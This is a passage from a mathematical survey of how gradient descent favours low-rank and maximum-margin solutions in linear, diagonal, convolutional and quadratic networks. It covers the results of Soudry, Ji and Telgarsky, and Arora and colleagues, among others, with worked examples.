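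Li and colleagues changed the algorithm to deal with both. They dropped examples on which the network's current output exceeded a threshold, and rescaled $U$ after every step to cancel the identity term. The rescaling uses the squared Frobenius norm of the true weights, which they assumed to be known, though it can be estimated from the average label. With Gaussian inputs, square loss, $n$ hidden neurons and a small orthogonal start, about $nr^5\kappa^6$ examples are then enough for a test error of at most order $n\kappa\alpha$, in the same window of time as before. $UU^\top$ is then approximately low-rank, and so are the first-layer weights $U$. The theorem does not cover plain gradient descent, and Li and colleagues compare the rescaling to weight decay, so this is weaker evidence of implicit bias than the sensing theorem.

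The form of the measurements weakens it further. Once $m$ is well above $n$, the average of the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$ is close to the identity, so the average label is close to $\mathrm{tr}(UU^\top)$ for every network that fits the data. All such networks then have nearly the same nuclear norm. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi note that for some positive semidefinite measurements the data have only one positive semidefinite solution, so implicit bias cannot affect which solution is found. Gaussian measurement matrices, which have both positive and negative eigenvalues, do not have this problem.

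In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) removed the trace information by subtracting the identity from each $xx^\top$. They studied gradient flow when the widths of the true and trained networks both grow in proportion to $n$ and the number of examples grows like $n^2$. Using methods from statistical physics, with some steps not yet rigorous, they derived the exact number of examples needed for perfect recovery in the limit of vanishing weight decay. For training without weight decay, they conjectured a threshold and supported it numerically.

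## Linear classifiers whose layers become rank one (2018)

In matrix sensing the weights settle at finite values, and the low-rank results depend on a small start. In classification the weights grow without bound, so the influence of the start fades. The simplest case has one layer. Take examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$, write $z_i=y_ix_i$, and suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector $w$ satisfies $w^\top z_i>0$ for every $i$. Usually many such vectors exist. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that logistic regression by gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator

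$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top z_i\ge1\text{ for every }i .$$

The theorem holds from any start and for any fixed step size below a threshold that depends on the data and the loss.

This happens because of the loss's exponential tail. For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is $\sum_i e^{-w^\top z_i}z_i$. An example with margin 10 has about 7 times the weight of one with margin 12. If $w$ doubles in length, the margins become 20 and 24 and the ratio rises to about 55. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the support vectors, which are the examples with the smallest margin. Since $w$ accumulates these gradients, its direction tends to a non-negative combination of support vectors. This is the KKT condition for the problem above, and it is sufficient for optimality because the problem is convex.

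Soudry and colleagues also found the rate. The weights follow $w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$, where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The loss therefore falls like $1/t$, but the error in direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Two examples, $z_1=(1,0)$ and $z_2=(0,2)$, are enough to see the difference. Here $\hat w=(1,\tfrac12)$, and gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero gives

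$$w_1=\ln(1+t),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\ln(1+4t).$$

The ratio $w_2/w_1$ should tend to 0.5. At $t=10^6$ the loss is about $10^{-6}$, but the ratio is still 0.55, and at $t=10^{12}$ the ratio is 0.525.

A heavier tail can change the limit itself. With the loss $1/u$ at margin $u$, the same two examples give a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.5, because distant examples never lose their influence. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies which tails lead to the maximum margin and how the tail and the step size affect the speed of convergence.

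### The theorem for deep linear networks

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, showed that gradient descent finds the same maximum-margin direction when the single vector $w$ is replaced by a fully connected linear network of any depth with one output. They assumed that the loss tends to zero and that both the weights and the gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, removed these assumptions and also worked out what happens to the individual layers.

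Let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the top left and right singular vectors of $W_k$. Their first theorem says that the loss tends to zero, every $\|W_k\|_F$ tends to infinity, and

$$\left\|\frac{W_k}{\|W_k\|_F}-u_kv_k^\top\right\|_F\to0,\qquad |v_{k+1}^\top u_k|\to1 .$$

Each normalised layer approaches a rank-one matrix, and the output direction of each layer aligns with the input direction of the next. Under stronger assumptions, the paper's second theorem shows that the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ also tends in direction to $\hat w$.

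| | Zero loss, rank-one layers, alignment | Maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network | linear, any depth and widths, one output | same |
| Loss | strictly decreasing to 0, unbounded for wrong answers, continuous derivative | exponential or logistic |
| Data | linearly separable | also: support vectors span the input space, or at least the span of the data; exceptional data sets of measure zero excluded |
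| Start | nonzero gradient; loss no larger than that of the zero predictor | same |
| Training | gradient flow, or gradient descent with steps that shrink as the weights grow, if the loss has a bounded, Lipschitz derivative | gradient flow, or the same gradient descent with the logistic loss |

If the loss is strictly convex, as the logistic loss is, a random start that is equally likely to produce a predictor or its negative meets the condition on the initial loss at most half the time. The losses of the two predictors average to more than the loss of the zero predictor, so at most one of them can meet the condition. Setting the first layer to zero and the others to a nonzero product always meets it.

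Some condition on the starting point is necessary. Ji and Telgarsky give an example with two weight vectors and loss $e^{-w_1^\top w_2}$, starting at $w_1=-w_2$. The flow preserves this relation, so both vectors shrink to zero and the loss never falls below 1. This failure requires $w_1+w_2$ to be exactly zero at the start. Any nonzero sum grows, so almost every start in this example avoids the failure.

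### Why the layers approach rank one

The proof starts from the conserved matrices $D_k=W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top$. Let $v$ be the top right singular vector of $W_{k+1}$. Then

$$\|W_k\|_2^2\;\ge\;v^\top W_kW_k^\top v\;=\;\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2-v^\top D_kv\;\ge\;\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2-\|D_k\|_2 .$$

Taking the trace of $D_k$ gives a matching identity for the Frobenius norms:

$$\|W_k\|_F^2=\|W_{k+1}\|_F^2-\mathrm{tr}\,D_k .$$

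Write $e_k=\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2$ for the part of the squared norm that lies outside the top singular value. Subtracting the first line from the second gives $e_k\le e_{k+1}+\|D_k\|_2-\mathrm{tr}\,D_k$. The last layer is a row vector, so it has one singular value and $e_L=0$. Adding up the inequalities from layer $k$ to the last layer yields, for every layer and at every time,

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D,\qquad D=\max_j\|W_j(0)\|_F^2-\|W_L(0)\|_F^2+\sum_{j=1}^{L-1}\|D_j\|_2 .$$

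The right side depends only on the initial weights, so the part of the squared Frobenius norm outside the top singular value stays bounded, and its share of the total vanishes as the weights grow. For example, if $D=1$ and a layer's squared Frobenius norm reaches 100, its squared spectral norm is at least 99 and its stable rank is at most $100/99\approx1.01$.

A bound on the stable rank still allows the ordinary rank to be large. In fact, the small singular values of the next-to-last layer hardly change. Since $D_{L-1}$ is constant and $W_L$ is a row vector, $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ can differ from its initial value only by adding one rank-one matrix and subtracting another. Every singular value below the top one therefore stays between the initial values of its two neighbours in the ordering. The layer approaches rank one because its top singular value outgrows the others, not because the others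 shrink.

The initial scale therefore matters a great deal in practice, even though the theorem allows any scale. For three layers of width 1,000 whose random entries have variance 1/1,000, a common choice, $D$ is about 1,000, and the bound reaches 1.01 only when each layer has a squared norm near 100,000. If the maximum margin of the data is 0.1, the training loss would then be around $e^{-3{,}000{,}000}$, far below anything a computer can represent. With initial weights a hundred times smaller, $D$ is about 0.1, and the bound reaches 1.01 at a loss of roughly 0.04.

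The proof that the loss tends to zero also uses alignment. Along gradient flow, the squared gradient norm integrates to at most the initial loss. After the first moment, the loss stays strictly below that of the zero predictor, so the product of the layers cannot return to zero. While the weights are bounded, this keeps the gradient for $W_1$ away from zero, so the flow can spend only a finite time in any bounded region. The conservation law then forces all the layers to grow together, and because they are aligned, the product $W_L\cdots W_2$ grows too. This product is a factor in the gradient for $W_1$. If the loss stayed above some positive level, that gradient would remain large, and its square could not have a finite integral.

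### What is new about the rank-one result

The end-to-end matrix is a single row, so its rank is at most one regardless of training, and its limit direction is the one that ordinary logistic regression finds. The theorem concerns only how the layers factor that row, and some factorizations have a much larger norm than necessary. If $\beta$ is a unit vector in 100 dimensions, a two-layer network can represent $\beta^\top$ with $W_1=I$ and $W_2=\beta^\top$, at a squared parameter norm of 101. The rank-one choice $W_1=u\beta^\top$ and $W_2=u^\top$, where $u$ is a unit vector, represents the same row with a squared norm of 2.

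The theorem's main content concerns unbalanced starts, where the layers approach rank-one matrices during training even if the hidden layers begin with full rank. With a balanced start the result is unsurprising, because every layer has the same rank as the last one, which is one from the beginning.

### Diagonal and convolutional networks

Fully connected networks with one output are unusual because their limit does not depend on depth. Gunasekar and colleagues explained this by computing the smallest squared parameter norm a network needs to represent a given linear predictor $\beta$. For a fully connected network of depth $L$, it is $L\|\beta\|_2^{2/L}$. This increases with the Euclidean length of $\beta$ for every $L$, so minimising it under margin constraints gives the same predictor at every depth.

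In a diagonal linear network, each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own weight, so $\beta_i$ is a product of $L$ numbers. The cheapest way to form it is to make all $L$ factors equal in size, which costs $L|\beta_i|^{2/L}$. The total is

$$L\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/L}.$$

For a two-layer diagonal network, the cost is twice the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\beta$, which is the standard penalty for finding sparse vectors. At greater depth, the cost favours sparsity more strongly. With a single example $z=(2,1)$, the constraint is $2\beta_1+\beta_2\ge1$. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.2), while the two-layer diagonal cost is smallest at (0.5, 0).

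At depth 3 the global minimum is still (0.5, 0), with cost 1.89, but (0, 1) is now a local minimum with cost 3. Moving away from it makes $\beta_1$ slightly positive, and $|\beta_1|^{2/3}$ rises too steeply near zero for that to lower the cost. Training a deeper network can therefore favour sparse predictors and still end at one that doesn't have the lowest cost.

Convolutional networks behave the same way after a Fourier transform. Gunasekar and colleagues studied circular convolutions with filters as long as the input, followed by a fully connected last layer. The Fourier transform turns convolution into coordinatewise multiplication, so the network is diagonal in frequency space. With one convolutional layer, gradient descent on the exponential loss converges in direction to the separator with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients among those satisfying the margin constraints.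 This separator tends to use few frequencies. For deeper networks, with $L$ layers in total, the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point of the same problem with the absolute values raised to the power $2/L$.

These results assume that the loss vanishes and that the weights, the gradients and the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. Filters shorter than the input, as in practical convolutional networks, can change the bias.

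For diagonal networks with three or more layers and the square loss, earlier results mostly described gradient flow, or needed exponentially small steps. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) proved that the weights converge under both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent at any depth, provided that the layers start with identical weights and the steps are suitably small. The limit solves the same kind of minimisation problem as for gradient flow, but with a perturbed starting point. The perturbation shrinks to zero as the step size does, so small initial weights still lead to nearly sparse solutions.

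The link to rank appears once a fully connected network has several outputs. The end-to-end map is then a matrix $Z$, and the smallest squared parameter norm that can produce it is

$$L\sum_i\sigma_i(Z)^{2/L},$$

the diagonal cost with singular values in place of coordinates. In 2018 Gunasekar and colleagues suspected that deeper networks with several outputs would favour sparse singular values, and left the question open.

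### More than two classes

Ji and Telgarsky's derivation uses the assumption of a single output only once, to set $e_L=0$. With $K$ outputs, applying the same steps to the $K$ largest singular values shows that the normalised layers approach matrices of rank at most $K$ as the weights diverge. The rank cannot fall to one if there are three or more classes, because in a rank-one matrix of outputs every example gets a multiple of the same score vector, so only two classes can ever have the highest score.

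Neural collapse, the usual candidate for the limit, is a pattern that often appears late in the training of classifiers. All examples of a class share one feature vector, and the class averages, once centred, point in directions as far apart as possible. In a linear network with $K$ balanced classes, the matrix of outputs is then a multiple of $I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which has $K-1$ equal nonzero singular values, so its rank is one below the maximum.

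In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked whether depth alone changes this outcome. They studied a deep linear network with orthogonal inputs, width at least $K$, balanced classes and the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. This model is known as the deep unconstrained features model because it also describes the last layers of a flexible network when the features entering them are treated as free parameters. Once the loss is small enough, every limit direction of gradient flow is a KKT point of a multiclass max-margin problem, which minimises the squared parameter norm subject to the correct class's score exceeding every other class's score by at least 1.

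The table uses the formula for the smallest parameter norm to compare candidates for ten classes with one example each. The features count as the first of the $L$ trained matrices. One alternative to neural collapse groups the classes in pairs and gives the two classes in each pair opposite features. Another places the ten classes at the corners of a regular polygon in the plane.

| Trained matrices $L$ | Neural collapse (rank 9) | Opposite pairs (rank 5) | Regular polygon (rank 2) |
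|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 104.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 36 | 28.3 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 57.4 | 38.4 |

Of the three, neural collapse has the lowest objective value with two matrices, the pairs with three or four, and the polygon with ten. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the global optimum for three matrices and at least six classes, or for four or more matrices and at least four classes. As the depth tends to infinity, the polygon becomes optimal among positive semidefinite output matrices in which all features have equal length and all examples of a class have the same output. A network with a single hidden layer of width 2 has the same optimum, so making the network very deep here acts like severely limiting its width.

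The advantage of low rank comes from repeated multiplication. If a matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and $r$ equal nonzero singular values, each is $1/\sqrt r$. The product of $L$ such matrices with aligned singular vectors has Frobenius norm $r^{-(L-1)/2}$. For four matrices this is 0.037 at rank 9 and 0.354 at rank 2. The low-rank solutions separate the classes by smaller angles but produce larger outputs for the same parameter norm, and with enough depth the gain in output outweighs the loss in angle.

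Researchers had found a similar preference for low rank before, but with an explicit penalty on the squared norm. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed it for the square loss, and *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended it to cross-entropy. Both papers attributed the low rank to the penalty. The 2026 theorem has no penalty, so depth is sufficient to produce the preference.

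Whether training actually reaches the low-rank optimum is less certain, because neural collapse remains a local optimum at every depth. To follow the path of training, Garrod and colleagues used a special balanced start in which the singular vectors never change and the number of classes is a power of two. With suitably scaled singular values $a_i$ of the output matrix, the early dynamics are roughly

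$$\dot a_i=a_i^{\,2-2/L}(1-a_i).$$

With two matrices, the relative growth rate is $1-a_i$, so smaller singular values catch up and the flow moves towards neural collapse. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) had proved that this continues throughout training. With four matrices, the relative rate is $\sqrt{a_i}\,(1-a_i)$, which is almost twice as high for a singular value of 0.04 as for one of 0.01. Initial differences therefore widen, and some trajectories provably move away from neural collapse permanently. Neural collapse becomes a stable direction only after the sum of the $a_i$ exceeds $(K-1)(L-2)/L$, by which time the output matrix may already be close to low rank.

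Greater width reduces this effect by making the initial differences smaller. Garrod and colleagues proved that, for small Gaussian initial weights, the initial velocity of the output matrix becomes proportional to the neural collapse matrix as the width tends to infinity. All the relevant singular values then start growing at nearly the same rate, so depth has little difference to amplify. The theorem covers only the first instant of training, but in their simulations wider networks also finished with higher effective rank. The outcome can vary between runs of the same architecture. With ten classes, four matrices and width 100, one solution had an effective rank of 8.9, close to neural collapse, and another had 4.3.

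*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds a related trade-off in how tightly the examples of each class cluster. Every layer reduces the spread within classes by the same factor, and in wide networks only the ratio of depth to width matters. The law assumes a symmetry between inputs that sampled data generally lack, and it does not describe the arrangement of the class averages, which determines their rank.

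Evidence from nonlinear networks is consistent with the linear theory. In 2018 Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, a convolutional network ending in three dense layers, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm in those layers was far above its minimum, which indicates some concentration of the singular values but not rank one. Garrod and colleagues attached ReLU layers to another convolutional network, ResNet-20, and trained it without weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding layers lowered the effective rank of the average outputs per class, more strongly on MNIST, and widening the layers generally raised it. Across 45 MNIST models, lower effective rank tended to go with worse generalisation, as one would expect if low-rank solutions gain confidence at the expense of separation between classes.

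## How depth separates large singular values from small ones (2019)

In the deep classifiers of the last section, a singular value $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $a^{2-2/L}$. The same factor appears in the growth rate for every balanced deep linear network, whatever the loss, and it is the main reason to expect low rank from a small initialisation. The work behind it began with Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), whose *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* solved gradient flow exactly for a two-layer linear network with square loss and whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance).

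With such inputs the loss is, up to a constant, $\tfrac12\|W-M\|_F^2$, where $W$ is the end-to-end matrix and $M$ the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. Let $M$ have singular values $\mu_r$. Saxe and colleagues chose initial layers whose singular vectors match each other and those of $M$. The components of $M$ then do not interact. If a component has strength $a$ in one layer and $b$ in the other, it follows

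$$\dot a=b(\mu-ab),\qquad \dot b=a(\mu-ab).$$

For $a=b$, the product $\sigma=ab$ satisfies $\dot\sigma=2\sigma(\mu-\sigma)$, and from a start $\sigma(0)=\alpha$ the solution is

$$\sigma(t)=\frac{\alpha\mu}{\alpha+(\mu-\alpha)e^{-2\mu t}} .$$

Each component follows an S-shaped curve. It initially grows like $e^{2\mu t}$ but stays near zero for a long time, and it reaches half its target at about $t=\ln(\mu/\alpha)/(2\mu)$. Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to $\mu$, so components with larger $\mu$ are learned first.

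The matched start is artificial, so Saxe and colleagues also trained from small random weights. Their data had 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 output features generated by a branching tree. The exact curves approximated learning from random weights well, although competition between components delayed it somewhat. A network with tanh activations followed similar curves, though they expected this similarity to depend on the task.

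### The singular value equation

Arora and colleagues extended this to any depth and any analytic loss $\ell(W)$, assuming gradient flow from a balanced start. Write $G=\nabla\ell(W)$. The product rule and the earlier formula for $\dot W_k$ give

$$\dot W=-\sum_{k=1}^{L}(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\,G\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1).$$

In a balanced network the inner rotations cancel, so the products on either side of $G$ are powers of $WW^\top$ and $W^\top W$:

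$$\dot W=-\sum_{k=1}^{L}(WW^\top)^{\frac{L-k}{L}}\,G\,(W^\top W)^{\frac{k-1}{L}} .$$

Now differentiate $\sigma_r=u_r^\top Wv_r$, where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the singular vectors of $W$. The terms with $\dot u_r$ and $\dot v_r$ vanish, because a unit vector always moves at right angles to itself. This leaves $\dot\sigma_r=u_r^\top\dot Wv_r$. Each of the $L$ terms in the sum contributes $\sigma_r^{2(L-k)/L}\,\sigma_r^{2(k-1)/L}=\sigma_r^{2-2/L}$, so

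$$\dot\sigma_r=-L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\,\langle\nabla\ell(W),u_rv_r^\top\rangle .$$

The pull on component $r$, $g_r=-\langle\nabla\ell(W),u_rv_r^\top\rangle$, is the rate at which the loss falls as $\sigma_r$ increases. When $W$ is trained directly ($L=1$), the singular value moves at speed $g_r$. A depth-$L$ factorisation multiplies that speed by $L\sigma_r^{2-2/L}$. Under equal pulls at depth 2, a singular value of 0.01 therefore moves at 1/100 of the speed of a singular value of 1. The ratio is about 1/460 at depth 3 and 1/1,000 at depth 4.

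The relative growth rate is $\dot\sigma_r/\sigma_r=L\sigma_r^{1-2/L}g_r$, so under equal pulls the ratio between two components widens only from depth 3 on. Cohen and Razin integrate the equation. With $P_r(t)=\int_0^tg_r$ for the accumulated pull, the solutions are

$$\sigma_r(t)=\sigma_r(0)\,e^{2P_r(t)}\quad(L=2),\qquad \sigma_r(t)^{-(1-2/L)}=\sigma_r(0)^{-(1-2/L)}-(L-2)P_r(t)\quad(L\ge3).$$

### A fully observed example

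In one example, the target $M$ has singular values 2 and 1, all its entries are observed, and the loss is $\tfrac12\|W-M\|_F^2$. $W$ starts with the singular vectors of $M$ and with both singular values equal to $\alpha=10^{-6}$. Then $g_r=\mu_r-\sigma_r$, which is nearly $\mu_r$ while $\sigma_r$ is small.

At depth 2, this early-phase approximation gives $\sigma_1\approx\alpha e^{4t}$ and $\sigma_2\approx\alpha e^{2t}$. The first component reaches 1 when $e^{4t}=10^6$, and the second is then $10^{-6}\cdot10^3=10^{-3}$. At depth 3, $\sigma_r^{-1/3}\approx100-\mu_rt$. The first component rises sharply at $t\approx50$, when $\sigma_2^{-1/3}\approx50$ and so $\sigma_2\approx8\cdot10^{-6}$.

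For general targets, the second component has reached about $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$ at depth 2, and about $\alpha(1-\mu_2/\mu_1)^{-L/(L-2)}$ at larger depths. In this example, it therefore grows from $\alpha$ to about $\sqrt\alpha$ in a two-layer network, but only by a constant factor in a deeper one. Solving the full equation gives the following values.

| Depth | First component reaches half its target | Second component at that time | Second component reaches half its target |
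|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t=0.69$ | 0.5 | $t=0.69$ |
| 2 | $t=3.63$ | $1.4\cdot10^{-3}$ | $t=6.91$ |
| 3 | $t=49.7$ | $7.8\cdot10^{-6}$ | $t=99.2$ |
| 4 | $t=249.9$ | $4.0\cdot10^{-6}$ | $t=499.7$ |

At every depth of 2 or more, the second component takes about twice as long as the first. Greater depth makes the transitions sharper but also delays them much longer when the networks start from the same end-to-end matrix.

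All these runs end at $M$, whatever its rank, so the low rank is temporary. It can become permanent when only some entries of $M$ are observed. If $W$ fits all of those entries after learning one component, the loss and its gradient are zero, and the other singular values stay tiny.

### Learning one component at a time

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, showed that two-layer linear networks learn components in exact steps in the limit of vanishing initialisation. They started the singular values of each layer at $e^{-\delta}$ and measured time in units of $\delta$, since the time before a component is learned grows in proportion to $\delta$. As $\delta\to\infty$, component $r$ is zero before the rescaled time $1/\mu_r$ and fully learned after it. The rank of the end-to-end matrix increases by one at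 each of these times and stays constant between them. This limit is an early form of greedy low-rank learning, which a later section covers.

Their theorem also allows correlated inputs if the input correlations have nearly the same principal directions as the correlations between inputs and outputs. Linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs, meet this condition exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch was about 0.03 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet, whereas the distance from whitened inputs was about 0.7 for all three. However, the limit theorem requires the mismatch to vanish extremely fast as the initial weights shrink, so the measured values make the assumption plausible but do not satisfy it.

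Gidel and colleagues describe the matrix on the $k$-th plateau as the best fit of rank $k$. This is correct for whitened inputs and for autoencoders, but other correlated inputs need an extra condition. The order in which the network learns components depends only on $\mu_r$, whereas learning component $r$ lowers the loss by $\mu_r^2/(2\lambda_r)$, where $\lambda_r$ is the input variance in that component's direction. With $\mu=(2,1)$ and $\lambda=(10,1)$, the network learns the component that lowers the loss by 0.2 before the one that lowers it by 0.5.

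The same paper covers gradient descent with finite steps, which earlier exact solutions did not. The step size $\eta$ must be below $1/(2\mu_1)$ and small compared with the relative gaps between neighbouring singular values. These conditions require $\eta<0.25$ for singular values 2 and 1, and $\eta<0.014$ for 2 and 1.9.

How small must the start be in practice? Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth: How Incremental Learning Drives Generalization*, answered this for fully observed positive semidefinite targets and an end-to-end start of $\alpha I$. They call the learning of two components incremental if the larger one reaches a fraction $f$ of its target before the smaller one passes a fraction $s$ of its own. Let $q=\mu_1/\mu_2>1$, and let $\alpha^*$ be the largest start for which this happens. For $s<\tfrac14$ and $f>\tfrac34$, they proved

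$$s\mu_2\left(\frac{s}{qf}\right)^{\frac{1}{(1-f)(q-1)}}\le\alpha^*\le s\mu_2\left(\frac{s}{qf}\right)^{\frac{1-s}{q-1}}\qquad(L=2),$$

$$s\mu_2\left(\frac{(1-f)(q-1)}{1+(1-f)(q-1)}\right)^{\frac{L}{L-2}}\le\alpha^*\le s\mu_2\left(\frac{q-1}{q-s}\right)^{\frac{L}{L-2}}\qquad(L\ge3).$$

At depth 2, the gap $q-1$ is in the denominator of an exponent, so the initial value must be exponentially small when two targets are close. From depth 3 on, it only needs to be as small as a power of the gap. With $s=0.1$ and $f=0.9$, solving the singular value equation for targets 2 and 1 gives a largest allowed initial value of about $7\cdot10^{-4}$ at depth 2 and 0.014 at depth 3. For targets 1.1 and 1, the values are $3\cdot10^{-21}$ and $9\cdot10^{-5}$. For these closer targets, each layer has an initial scale of $6\cdot10^{-11}$ at depth 2, which is unrealistically small for initialising a network, and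 0.045 at depth 3, which is realistic.

Gissin and colleagues proved a similar exponential condition for gradient descent at depth 2, with a step size below about $0.83/\mu_1$, but did not extend this finite-step theorem to deeper networks. They also showed that a network with quadratic activations follows the depth-2 equation if its loss is the variance of the error instead of the mean squared error.

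### The matrix completion experiments

No exact solution is available when entries are missing, so Arora and colleagues ran experiments. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, which have 975 and 1,900 degrees of freedom, from varying numbers of randomly chosen entries. The networks had 2, 3 or 4 layers of width 100, and both the step size and the standard deviation of the random initialisation were $10^{-3}$. Depths 3 and 4 recovered the hidden entries much more accurately than depth 2 when few entries were observed, and all depths did well when many were observed.

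Arora and colleagues then compared these solutions with the minimum-nuclear-norm completion. When observations were scarce, the networks reached a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm, and both differences were larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. This was evidence against the nuclear norm conjecture, which was refuted a year later. Halving or quartering the standard deviation of the initialisation changed the results at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4, as one would expect from the thresholds of Gissin and colleagues.

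They tracked the singular values during training on 2,000 observed entries of a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 ratings from MovieLens 100K. As the depth increased from 1 to 3, small singular values moved more slowly and large ones faster, and the final matrices had effectively lower rank. Greater depth also helped in the sensing experiments of Chou and colleagues. A 2026 theorem, discussed in a later section, covers depth when only some entries are observed.

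Depth does not always change the limit, though. For commuting measurements, the 2017 theorem gives the minimum nuclear norm solution as the limit. Arora and colleagues extended it to every depth, provided all layers start at $\alpha I$. In the earlier example with the measurement $x_1+2x_2=2$, two-layer and three-layer networks both tend to $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ as the initialisation shrinks, but at different rates. From an end-to-end start of $10^{-4}I$, the unwanted entry $x_1$ ends at 0.010 with two layers and at 0.0007 with three.

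Singular values that are exactly tied stay tied at any depth. If the only measurement is $x_1+x_2=1$, the two entries start equal, receive the same gradient and both end at ½. The result has rank 2, even though $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ has rank 1, fits equally well and has the same nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues constructed similar ties in every dimension from 3 up, so a deeper network does not always minimise a measure closer to rank, such as the sum of $\sigma_r^p$ with $p<1$.

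### Why settled singular vectors are an assumption

The results so far share three conditions: balanced or nearly balanced layers, a small initialisation, and small steps. Initialising at $\alpha I$ makes the layers exactly balanced, and small random initialisation makes them approximately so. The fourth condition, that the singular vectors have settled, is harder to justify. The table shows where this condition enters each result. All four results concern the end-to-end matrix.

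| Result | Network | Loss and data | Singular vectors | Training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | 2 layers | square loss, whitened inputs | match the target from the start | gradient flow | exact path to the target |
| Gidel and colleagues | 2 layers | square loss, restricted input correlations | match the target from the start | gradient flow and descent | one component at a time, ending at a least-squares solution |
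| Gissin and colleagues | any depth | square loss, fully observed | match the target from the start | gradient flow; descent at depth 2 | largest start that separates two components |
| Arora and colleagues | any depth, balanced | any analytic loss | free to move | gradient flow | speed of each singular value, with no claim about the limit |

The singular value equation holds exactly even while the singular vectors rotate. But it does not by itself imply low rank, because the pull $g_r$ depends on the directions $u_r$ and $v_r$. A proof that a second component stays small must show that its accumulated pull stays below that of the first, and the equation does not provide that bound. Arora and colleagues used the equation to derive a widening gap between singular values for a single measurement, but they assumed that the singular vectors stop moving after some time.

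As a partial result, the paper proves that if the singular vectors of $W$ are stationary, then they are also singular vectors of the gradient. The theorem does not establish whether the vectors become stationary.

With missing entries, they generally cannot settle before the first component has grown. Take the 2 × 2 completion problem with known entries 1, 2 and 2. At $W=0$ the negative gradient is

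$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose leading singular vector lies at 38° to the first axis. The rank-1 completion, with 4 in the missing corner, has its singular vector along (1, 2), at 63°. A network that starts near zero and ends at this completion has to turn its leading vector by about 25° while the corresponding singular value grows. The gradient itself changes direction along the way, because the model's own guess for the hidden entry feeds into the fit of the others.

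The leading singular vectors of $W$ should stay close to those of the gradient as training proceeds. The formula for $\dot W$ scales the part of the gradient along $u_rv_s^\top$ by a factor that depends on both singular values. At depth 2, Cohen and Razin's general expression for this factor reduces to $\sigma_r+\sigma_s$. With singular values 1 and 0.01, the factor is 2 for growth of the large component, 0.02 for growth of the small one, and 1.01 for the mixed directions that turn the leading vectors. The factor for turning is therefore about fifty times the factor for growing the small component. In the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues, the singular vectors of $W$ did stay close to those of the gradient for as long as $W$ was moving. This supports the low-rank picture but does not prove it.

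### Alignment from a random start

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) closes part of the gap for fully observed targets. It studies gradient flow on a two-layer network with square loss and whitened inputs. The input, hidden and output dimensions and the rank of the target all grow in proportion. One layer starts at zero, and the other at $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times a random matrix with orthonormal columns. The layers are therefore not balanced, and the singular vectors of their product start with no relation to the target.

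As $\rho\to0$, training separates into two phases. First, the singular vectors align with those of the target in a time that does not grow as $\rho$ shrinks, while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss then falls at times of order $\log(1/\rho)$. At time $t=c\log(1/\rho)$, the network has recovered the singular values above $1/(2c)$, up to the number its width allows. The exact solutions of 2013 gave the same order of learning but required a matched start. Simulations with dimension 500, hidden width 375 and a target of rank 275 agreed with the predicted limits.

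A small network pauses near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, before it learns each new component. In the high-dimensional limit, the singular values form a continuum, and the network learns them continuously from largest to smallest. A target with hundreds of similar singular values therefore produces no clear low-rank plateau, even if the network still learns the larger ones first.

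The proof relies on the singular vectors having a fixed target, which they do when the inputs are whitened, because the whole matrix is then observed. In matrix completion the target changes during training, as in the 2 × 2 example, and Martin and colleagues do not address that case.

### Gradient noise and noisy targets

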